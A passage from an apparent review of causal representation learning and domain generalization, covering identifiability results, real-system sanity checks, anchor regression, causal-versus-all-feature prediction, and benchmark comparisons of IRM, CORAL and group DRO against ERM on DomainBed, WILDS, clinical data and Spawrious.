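- **Temporal structure.** In a sequence, each variable depends on the previous state in its own way. Some methods also need to know which variable was intervened on at each step.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) prove that data from interventions can determine the causal variables and the graph of their relations, up to the order and scale of the variables. They assume that the causal variables follow a linear structural equation model with Gaussian noise. A function that may be nonlinear turns these variables into observations, adding no noise and mapping different settings to different observations. The learner has unlimited data from the system without interventions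 and from one further environment for each causal variable, in which an intervention acts on that variable alone.

The learner may thus list the angle before the brightness, or measure brightness in different units or with the opposite sign. This does not harm prediction, but someone still has to work out which learned variable is which. The theorem's requirement for single interventions, where environments change one variable at a time, is harder to meet. Two hospitals, for example, usually differ in their patients, equipment and procedures at once.

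### A test on a real optical system

Most papers in the field test their methods on synthetic data that follow the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. A computer sets five inputs, which are the true causal variables: the red, green and blue brightness of the lamp (R, G and B) and the angles θ1 and θ2 of two polarizing filters. The outputs are the camera's images and the readings of several sensors.

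The light that reaches the camera is proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a small constant, because the filters never block all of it. Reflections from the filter frames also reveal the individual angles. A small network trained on the correct values recovered all five inputs from the images almost perfectly, so the images contain enough information to determine them.

The researchers set the statistical relations among the five inputs to match each method's assumptions, so the experiment tests only the step from causal variables to observations. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and repeated every experiment on its output to check whether imperfections in the real measurements caused any failures.

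They tested one method from each of three families. Contrastive CRL is the method of Buchholz and colleagues. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from each of five interventions. CITRIS learns from sequences and is told which input, if any, was intervened on at each step. It trained on 80,000 consecutive observations. These were their scores, as averages over five runs:

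| Method and measure | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, correlation with the true variables | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for the matching variable | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a wrong variable | near 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The correlation is the average over the five variables under the best possible matching. A reversed arrow in the graph counts as two errors. R² is the share of a true variable's variance that the learned variables can predict, so CITRIS's learned variables were poor predictors of the inputs they were assigned to and better predictors of some of the others.

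The third method, multiview CRL, compares different sets of measurements. It recovered the three colours from the images and sensors near the lamp, even though different colour settings can give similar readings on those sensors, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles, although this should have been easier because the second set of measurements came from a sensor that simply measured the angle. The part of the model that processed the sensor readings worked, but the part that processed the images did not pick up the angle, even though a network with the same architecture could when trained with the correct answers.

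Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure of contrastive CRL to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filter angles change the relative strength of these two noise sources. The method assumes a noise-free process and must detect interventions from subtle statistical differences that such noise may hide. This explanation doesn't fit the other two methods, which did about as badly on the simulated data. For those methods, Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of violated assumptions and failed optimization, but they couldn't rule out the choice of architecture or a lack of data.

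The methods were also fragile. Preprocessing and network design drastically affected some of them, and contrastive CRL failed in early trials where the causal model's noise did not have a mean of zero. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over hyperparameters, reproduced the original synthetic experiments and consulted the inventors of two of the methods, so simple mistakes are unlikely to explain the results. Three methods can't represent the whole field, and the selection favored those with available code. But the results contradict the expectation that a method with an identifiability theorem will work on an easy real system. The theorems assume unlimited data of the right kind and a perfect optimizer.

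Even if a method succeeded, its designer would have trouble confirming it. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) analyses images produced by a causal factor, which determines the label, and an environmental factor that is only correlated with it. If the training environments cover every value of the causal factor, a classifier that is optimal in all of them is also optimal in new environments when either its representation depends on the causal factor alone or the training environments cover every combination of the two factors. Nobody can verify either condition with only a few environments. Forcing a representation to look the same across environments can also remove information about the causal factor, which no classifier built on that representation can restore.

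### When predicting from causes is the best choice

If the causal variables are known, a linear model with the true causal coefficients has the lowest worst-case error over interventions of any size on the predictors. This is because any weight on an effect of Y lets the error grow without limit, as in the three-variable example.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that also shows the cost. Y stands for skin cancer, X1 and X2 for two causes, and X3 and X4 for two symptoms:

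- Y ← X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 ← Y + noise
- X4 ← Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the averages of X1, X2 and X3 each receive an extra shift of t, while the relation between Y and X4 stays the same. The mean squared errors of three predictors trained on the old population are:

- 1 for the two causes
- 1/2 for the two causes and the stable symptom X4
- 1/3 + t²/9 for all four variables

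With no shift, a model that uses only the causes has three times the error of the full model. The full model has lower error than the causes-only model until t reaches 2.45, and lower error than a model using the three stable variables until t reaches 1.22. At t = 10, the full model's error is 11.4. Adding X4 to the causes halves the error whatever the shift, so ignoring every symptom is never the best choice here, but using X4 this way requires knowing that it is the stable symptom.

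A predictor based on an incomplete list of causes can do worse than the full model. Suppose two training populations differ only in the average of X1. Invariant causal prediction then correctly reports X1 as a cause, but reports nothing else. The predictor based on X1 alone misses the shift in X2, so its error is 2 + t², which is worse than the full model's for every t. IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learn the full model here, because the relation between Y and the four variables is the same in both training populations.

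### Anchor regression as a compromise

Shifts in practice are rarely arbitrarily large. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The method requires an anchor, which is a variable, such as the hospital or the time period, that creates differences within the data but is not affected by the predictors or the target.

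The method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor can explain and a remainder. If the anchor is the hospital, the explained part is the average error at that hospital. Anchor regression then chooses the coefficients that minimize

average of (remainder)² + γ · average of (explained part)²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes models whose predictions are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard technique in economics. That technique recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the predictors and is unrelated to hidden common causes. The solution for any γ is easy to compute because it is a least-squares regression on transformed data.

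For example, let X1 cause Y and Y cause X2, with noise of variance 1 in both steps. One training hospital records X2 one unit too high and another, equally large, records it one unit too low. Anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X1 the rest. In a new hospital that records X2 with an offset of t, the mean squared errors are:

| Method | Weight on X2 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
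|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Cause only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among linear rules, the one with γ = 9 has the lowest worst-case error for offsets of up to 3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version of this result, where each γ corresponds to a maximum strength of shift. The guarantee still holds if the anchor directly influences the target, but the method can then no longer identify the causal coefficients.

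The anchor determines which shifts the method guards against. If both training hospitals had recorded X2 correctly, the anchor would explain none of the error, and every γ would give the least-squares solution. Choosing γ also requires guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues tested anchor regression on intensive-care records in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), with the source dataset as the anchor. They predicted a patient's creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. In a version based on boosted decision trees, values of γ above 1 reduced the squared error by around 1% on four datasets not used in training. The reduction was around 3% on data from a children's intensive care unit, the test set least like the others. The linear version reduced the error by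 around 1% to 3% on three datasets. The researchers consider these reductions substantial, but they are far smaller than those in the worked example.

### Causal features against all features

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the most direct test of prediction from causes. It uses 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divides naturally into domains. For example, in the task of predicting high or low income, the domains are regions of the United States, and New England is the unseen domain.

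They classified the columns for each task using published research and, for some of the hospital data, the advice of a medical practitioner. Causal features almost certainly influence the target and are hard to explain as its effects. The arguably causal group includes these features and those whose influence is only plausible or may run in both directions. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis may lead people to change how they eat. High blood pressure and heart disease count as anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes.

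Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main results, including boosted trees, neural networks and robust methods. They chose hyperparameters using only data from the training domains. The results for the unseen domains were one-sided:

- Models with all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error.
- Arguably causal features matched or beat the smaller causal set in all 16.
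- Models with only causal features often did little more than predict the most common label, in 7 of the 16 tasks.
- Accuracy fell significantly less between training and unseen domains with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop in only one, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common label.

Part of the gap arises because the causal sets contain much less information. The causal set for hospital mortality has 5 of the 7,491 columns, and the one for income has 4 of 23. We have no theoretical reason to expect high accuracy from so few columns. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they are larger, with 1,445 columns for hospital mortality and 15 for income. In 15 of the 16 tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full feature set, so they were no more stable.

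In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt considered some columns anti-causal, meaning that they are effects of the target. Used alone, these columns predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the unseen domain. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the unseen domain in all five tasks.

Automatic methods did not make the causal approach more successful. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, V-REx and three related methods never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where it was applied. PC, a classic algorithm for discovering causal graphs, did so in 4 of 14 tasks, and it implausibly listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

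Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation for why using all features works so well. If domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, which is a case of covariate shift, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others. Modern methods come close to the best classifier on tables with relatively few columns.

They also question whether causal relations are as stable as the theory assumes. Smaller classes improved school results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They argue that social scientists would regard such variation as normal.

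### Replies from the causal side

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these experiments did not test the causal theory under its own assumptions. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix to examine how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains in three of the tasks with the largest gaps. The relation changed most for many of the supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income task. If a feature's relation to the target changes this much, either the feature was misclassified or some unmeasured variable influences both. The relation hardly changed for many of the non-causal features, so a model that used them had additional, reliable information.

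The original study had partly anticipated misclassification. Removing any single causal feature, or adding any single feature to the arguably causal set, did not change the conclusion. Of 500 random feature subsets drawn for each task, none significantly outperformed the full set, except for a few in one task. That task was to predict whether students answer a question correctly, and leaving out the skill being tested, one of the clearest causes in the study, improved accuracy in unseen schools.

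These checks cover errors in one feature better than errors in several. The income table alone has more than eight million subsets of columns, so a random sample of 500 could easily miss a good one. No selection of columns can correct for an unrecorded cause, and Machlanski and colleagues note that unrecorded causes are usual.

Their other main argument is that a mild shift may not be enough to remove the advantage of a model that uses spurious features. They illustrate the role of the shift with simulated data in which

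y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. If s is also 1 in the test, the model with all features wins. If s is −1, the model with x alone wins. As written, though, the equation produces y from r just as it does from x, so the simulation demonstrates the danger of unstable features rather than any special virtue of causes.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues accept that using all features was the better choice in these datasets. They still disagree about the burden of proof. Nastl and Hardt want supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks on which those methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues explain the results after the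 fact, using data from the unseen domain to show which features were stable. A designer without such data can't tell beforehand whether the symptoms or the supposed causes will be stable.

Causal reasoning would plausibly have helped in some cases, including one that Nastl and Hardt themselves describe. A model trained on hospital records learned to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that those at low risk could be treated at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their mortality. Sending them home would have deprived them of that treatment. Using the model is itself a large intervention on a variable that the training data did not record as such.

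### Using a few labels from the new domain

Kostin and colleagues propose a way to avoid having to decide in advance. They assume that the designer has plenty of data from the old domain and a few labelled examples from the new one, which is a common situation, though no longer domain generalization. They use causal knowledge to list feature sets that might be stable, and the new examples help to choose among them.

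The procedure trains a linear model on the old data for each candidate set. It also trains a model on only half of the new examples and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, repeatedly discarding those too far from the combination. If no candidate survives the first comparison, it returns the model trained only on new data. The result is therefore never worse, up to a constant, than ignoring the old data.

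How many new examples are enough depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. With unlimited old data and a good candidate on the list, the procedure needs on the order of

log(number of candidates) / Δ

new examples, plus a minimum that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features d. By contrast, training on new data alone needs on the order of d/ε examples to come within ε of the best possible error. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 examples rather than something in the hundreds, before constants. Kostin and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about 1/Δ new examples, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better of two candidates.

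In the skin cancer example, the choice is between using all four variables and using only the three stable ones, and the margin is the difference between t²/9 and 1/6. At t = 3 the margin is 0.83, so a handful of examples can be enough to choose correctly. At t = 1.2 it is less than 0.01, so choosing correctly would take over a hundred examples, but a wrong choice would make almost no difference.

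Simulations of this example show when causal knowledge is useful. For small shifts, the procedure chose the full model whether the list contained two candidates or all 16 subsets of the variables. For large shifts, it found the three stable variables from either list, even with four new examples. The length of the list mattered for medium shifts. With four examples, the error rose above that of the stable model, especially for longer lists, but eight examples removed much of the difference. A few labels from the new domain could therefore replace most of the information the designer would have gotten from a causal graph.

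This matters because the causal graph is often unavailable. When Kostin and colleagues analyzed measurements of ten genes in human cells, with one gene as the target, invariant causal prediction accepted none of the possible feature sets, probably because many unobserved variables influence the genes. So they had to start from all 512 subsets of the other nine genes, with no causal knowledge.

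## Controlled comparisons with empirical risk minimization

A new training method can look better than ERM just because its inventors tuned it more carefully or gave it a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared set of datasets and rules for testing domain generalization methods, to remove such differences. Both also co-invented IRM, so bias against it is unlikely to explain their findings.

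### DomainBed

The first version of "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", from July 2020, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST modify the MNIST digits, and each domain of Rotated MNIST shows them turned by a different angle. Of the other five datasets, Terra Incognita contains pictures from camera traps, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and the domains of PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet are mostly styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.

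For each test, "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" held out one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out one. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. It ran this whole procedure three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

With hyperparameters chosen using data from the training domains, ERM had an average accuracy of 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, reached 67.2%. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Unlike IRM, it does not use the labels when it compares domains.

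The version Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms, including V-REx, and 58,000 networks. The averages over the seven datasets changed as follows:

| Data used to select the model | Version | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | July 2020 | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Training domains | Published | 66.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
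| One training domain left out | July 2020 | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| One training domain left out | Published | 63.2% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| Test domain (oracle) | July 2020 | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| Test domain (oracle) | Published | 68.7% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 69.2% |

The ranking under the first rule stayed the same. Under oracle selection, IRM went from slightly ahead of ERM to almost two points behind.

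Much of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9% in the published results with model selection on the training domains. That difference accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points between their averages, and the two methods are about level on the other six datasets. Group DRO also did badly on DomainNet, at 33.3%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their published table CORAL beat it by 1.8 points when they selected models by leaving out a training domain. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant, though with only three repetitions the study could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two. The results also varied between versions of the paper. ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita under the same leave-one-out rule was 46.2% in the first version and 41.4% in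 the published one, a larger change than most of the differences between methods. The study therefore shows that no method is clearly better than ERM on these datasets, but it doesn't show that they are all equally good.

ERM's lead over previously published results also shrank. In July 2020, their ERM beat the best published result on all four datasets they compared. By the time of publication, a competing method had reached 87.8% on PACS, against 85.5% for ERM, though ERM still had a slightly higher average, 81.9% to 81.6%. Some of the competing methods had used smaller networks.

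### Three ways to select a model

Every method in the comparison has hyperparameters that someone must choose without knowing what the test domain looks like. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is part of the learning problem and that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for making it, and they tried three such rules.

Under training-domain validation, the researcher sets aside part of the data from each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test data resemble the training data, an assumption that also justifies ERM.

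Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task of predicting on a new domain. For each hyperparameter setting, the researcher trains several models, each with a different training domain left out, and tests each model on the omitted domain. The researcher then chooses the setting with the best average result and uses it to train a final model on all the training domains. This method assumes that domains are random draws from a common source, so a new domain should differ from the old ones about as much as they differ from one another.

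Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to one evaluation per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training, and they don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They included it to see how well an algorithm could do with a good selection rule.

### Colored MNIST under each rule

On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depends on the model-selection rule. In the July 2020 version, IRM's average accuracy was 51.8% and ERM's was 52.0% with training-domain validation. With oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%.

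DomainBed uses each of the dataset's three environments in turn as the test domain, and these figures are averages over all three. The difficulty lies only in the one with reversed colors. If that domain is among the training data, color is useless on average and ERM learns the shape of the digit unaided. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) points out that only the reversed domain reveals whether a method relies on color. The published DomainBed results show it separately:

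| Data used to select the model | ERM, all three domains | IRM, all three domains | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 51.5% | 52.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| One training domain left out | 36.7% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 57.8% | 67.7% | 28.7% | 58.5% |

With training-domain validation, IRM's accuracy on the reversed domain was 10.2%, which is what a classifier gets by following color alone. In the training domains, color predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so a model that ignores color scores about 10 points lower on the validation data than one that follows it. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore rejects the models that IRM was designed to produce. The search also included models that follow color, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew the penalty weight λ evenly on a logarithmic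 scale from 0.1 to 100,000. About three of every 20 draws were below 1, where IRM behaves much like ERM.

Holding out a training domain for validation doesn't solve the problem. With two training domains, the model trains on one and is tested on the other. Color predicts the label in the same direction in both, so a model that relies on color still scores well. IRM also needs more than one training domain to have anything to compare. Its 23.1% accuracy has a standard error of 10.7 points and probably reflects one repetition out of three that scored near chance.

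The rule also lowered accuracy in the easier cases. When one training domain has the usual colors and the other has reversed colors, a model trained on either one does very badly on the other. A model that has learned nothing gets 50%, so the rule selects it. As a result, ERM's accuracy on the two domains with the usual colors was about 50% under this rule, compared with 72% and 73% under training-domain validation.

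Oracle selection raised even ERM's accuracy on the reversed domain from 10.0% to 28.7%, just by picking a different one of 20 ordinary models. IRM's rise to 58.5% is much larger, so its penalty does something ERM can't do. A suitable λ therefore exists, but it was hard to identify from the training environments.

The remaining guarantee is that some value of λ works if the environments are suitable. This is useful, but a designer can't rely on it without labelled test data. If the three domains are of equal size, the oracle's validation set contained about 4,700 labelled digits from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone with that many could simply train on them.

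In IRM's defense, training-domain validation favors ERM. It assumes, as ERM does, that test data resemble the training data, so any method that gives up training accuracy for stability will do worse under it. Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing hyperparameters on a separate dataset with several domains, which could work if that dataset has similar shifts. A designer who already suspects color could also build a small validation set in which color is uninformative, but this requires knowledge of the spurious feature, which IRM was meant to work without.

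More varied training domains would help too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* describes an experiment with a fourth domain. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, the methods' worst accuracy remained far below their typical accuracy. Most of that gap disappeared when the added domain instead reversed the colors, so that the methods were trained on a reversal before being tested on one.

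### WILDS

DomainBed's datasets can be criticized as unrealistic, since nobody needs to classify sketches after training only on photographs. *WILDS* (2020) instead collects ten datasets from real applications. The tasks include finding tumors in tissue samples from hospitals that supplied no training data, recognizing animals in images from new camera traps, predicting the properties of molecules with unfamiliar structures, and rating product reviews by new customers. The metrics are chosen to suit each application. For example, satellite image models are judged by their accuracy in the region where they do worst, and product review models by their accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile.

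Neither IRM nor CORAL outperformed ERM on any of the seven datasets in the early version of WILDS, according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021). On the tumor dataset, the accuracy of both was more than 10 percentage points below ERM's. CORAL's small lead in DomainBed thus did not carry over to these datasets.

A shortage of environments can't easily explain all of these results. DomainBed offers at most five training domains at a time, far fewer than the theory of IRM requires, but WILDS has more than 200 training camera traps, 5,008 reviewers and over 40,000 groups of molecules. However, even a large set of environments may not vary in the right way. The hospitals in the tumor dataset, for example, probably differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes the look of every slide but need not create a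 shortcut that predicts tumors.

Some datasets in WILDS involve subpopulation shift, where the test data contain the same groups as the training data and a model is judged on the group where it performs worst. Group labels are more useful for these datasets, as Idrissi and colleagues found on a version of one of them, CivilComments. DomainBed gave group DRO only the domains as groups, so its poor results there are little evidence of how it would perform with better-chosen groups.

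### Hospital data with planted shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods, including ERM, IRM, V-REx, group DRO and CORAL, on two medical problems. The first was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using the records of 30,680 patients in several regions of the United States. The second was to diagnose chest X-rays from a hospital outside the United States after training on American ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

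The X-ray data had a real distribution shift. On a set of eight diagnoses, ERM's AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on data from the test hospital. IRM, group DRO and CORAL all scored between 0.855 and 0.857. On pneumonia alone, CORAL reached 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's results varied by about 0.05 from run to run.

The intensive-care data contained hardly any shift. ERM did as well in the unseen region as a model trained there, so this part of the comparison could not show a benefit from robust methods. When the researchers increased the weight on the invariance penalties, performance in the unseen region fell.

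They then planted a shortcut. They added a column to the records that copied the patient's outcome, with errors. In the strongest version the column was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, and for 90% in the test region. They also kept one group of hospitals for validation, where the column was wrong half the time and so carried no information. This setup resembles Colored MNIST, but with real patients and many other useful variables. The AUROC in the test region was as follows:

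| Data used to select the model | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.317 | 0.359 |
| Intermediate validation group | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.677 | 0.689 |

ERM without the planted column reached about 0.87. With the column and selection on the training regions, all eight methods did worse than guessing, and the best reached 0.400. The choice of validation data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Selecting on the intermediate group instead of the training regions raised ERM's score by 0.37, while replacing ERM with IRM raised it by 0.04 or 0.06.

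Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods help only when the spurious relation is extreme, and that even then they fall far short of the result obtained without the shortcut. When the column's error rate averaged 30% in training instead of 10%, IRM was only 0.01 ahead of ERM when models were selected on the training regions. At 50%, ERM was sufficient. In another experiment, they added outcome-related noise to the patients' weight, and most methods, including ERM, did better when the training regions differed more.

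In a further test, the researchers dropped some patient records to make death much more common among men than women in the training regions, and to reverse this in the test region. With sex hidden from the models, ERM's AUROC was 0.766 and the other methods' ranged from 0.750 to 0.782. Giving the models the patient's sex lowered AUROC to 0.652 for ERM and at most 0.657 for the others. No method both reduced the gap in error rates between men and women and improved overall performance. The methods had region labels but were not set up to balance the four groups defined by sex and survival, so these results are not evidence against group DRO with groups of that kind.

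### Comparisons up to 2026

Later work has compared these methods with ERM on other kinds of data. GOOD, a benchmark for graphs, includes an artificial dataset with four types of shift. The researchers selected models on validation data that had also shifted. IRM was less accurate than ERM on three of the four shifts and 0.2 points more accurate on the other. Group DRO was less accurate than ERM on all four. V-REx was 2.7 points more accurate than ERM on one shift, but accuracy there varied by 4 points between V-REx's runs and by 10 between ERM's.

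On images, the older methods still trail ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.1% for IRM. Newer methods range from 85.2% to 87.3%, but part of their lead may come from a low ERM baseline. Fishr, a gradient-matching method, scores 85.5% in this table, the same as ERM scored on PACS in the published DomainBed study. The highest figures, 87.1% and 87.3%, come from mixture-of-experts networks, which send different inputs through different parts of the network. They change the architecture, so we can't credit the whole improvement to a better training objective.

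Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ordinary training, beat all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. The value of a comparison with ERM therefore depends on how carefully ERM was tuned.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests the idea on classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 8.4 points on datasets left out of training. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting and adversarial training against dataset-specific features, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, though the tuning was not exhaustive. A plausible cause is that the directions in the model's activity that identify the dataset overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt, so removing the dataset directions also damages the ones needed for detection.

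### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

If a benchmark has no features that help in training but mislead afterwards, using every feature doesn't hurt ERM, so the comparison can't test the benefit that IRM and related methods are designed to provide.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) observes that in the usual domain generalization benchmarks, the features specific to a domain don't correlate with the classes. PACS, for example, has both photographs and sketches of dogs and horses, so the drawing style doesn't help a model tell the animals apart. Accuracy drops on sketches because they look unfamiliar. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background predicts the label during training and then misleads the model at test time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew much the same distinction in 2020, noting that Colored MNIST was the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain seemed to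 affect the relation between image and label. They also asked whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the team behind NICO++, a set of 200,000 images, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found that they covered only a narrow range. Large pretrained models make these older tests even easier. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within a standard benchmark are not well separated. CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images, classifies them accurately without further training, possibly because it has already seen some of them. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warns that information from the test data can leak into the results even under DomainBed's rules, for example through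 the range of hyperparameters that researchers search.

### Accuracy on the line

Plotting many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on data like the training data can help show whether a benchmark contains a harmful shortcut. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, so the models that do best on familiar data also do best after the shift. Miller and colleagues described this pattern, called accuracy on the line, in 2021. It suggests that improving ordinary accuracy is enough to improve robustness.

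A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a model for Colored MNIST follows color on a fraction p of the images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. Then

accuracy in training = 75% + 10p

accuracy in the reversed domain = 75% − 65p

with both in percentage points as p goes from 0 to 1. Each point gained in training costs 6.5 points in the test, so the line falls steeply. If the plot for a benchmark rises instead, the models that are better in training are evidently not better because of a shortcut that fails in the test.

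In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticize the whole record. They argue that ERM leads, and that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, because the datasets don't include the shifts they are supposed to test. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that in a useful test, the relation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the test data, or at least become much noisier. It shows that the strong positive relation between the two accuracies disappears under this condition.

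A rising line could also mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, and both readings fit the same plots. If we call a benchmark valid only when good training accuracy goes with bad test accuracy, we select cases in which ERM does badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does. The criterion is reasonable for testing whether a method can resist a shortcut, but a hospital can't use it to judge how likely its own data are to contain one.

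Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the rising line can come from averaging over different kinds of test example. For example, if a shortcut still works for 80% of the test images and misleads on the other 20%, a model that relies on it more might gain 10 points of accuracy on the larger group and lose 15 on the smaller. Its overall accuracy would rise by 5 points, and the plot would not show that it did worse on one fifth of the images.

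The OODSelect method searched widely used benchmarks and found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data had lower accuracy. Because OODSelect looks for such subsets, it could find some by chance in any noisy dataset. Their size makes that less likely, as does the finding that the examples in a subset are similar in meaning. The result is good evidence that ERM's average accuracy hides systematic failures. It is not yet evidence for IRM or group DRO, which would have to do better on the same subsets without those subsets being identified in advance.

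### Spawrious

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that avoids the complaint about missing shortcuts. It contains about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, generated with a text-to-image model. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other, and all four breeds share one background in the remaining pictures. The test pairs those breed-specific backgrounds with different breeds. In the many-to-many version, two breeds appear on one pair of backgrounds and the other two on another pair, and the test swaps the pairs. Each version has three levels of difficulty.

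All methods reached 98% to 99% on data like the training data. Their average accuracies on the six test sets were much lower, and they differed by far more than in DomainBed:

| Method | Smaller network (ResNet-18) | Larger network (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% |

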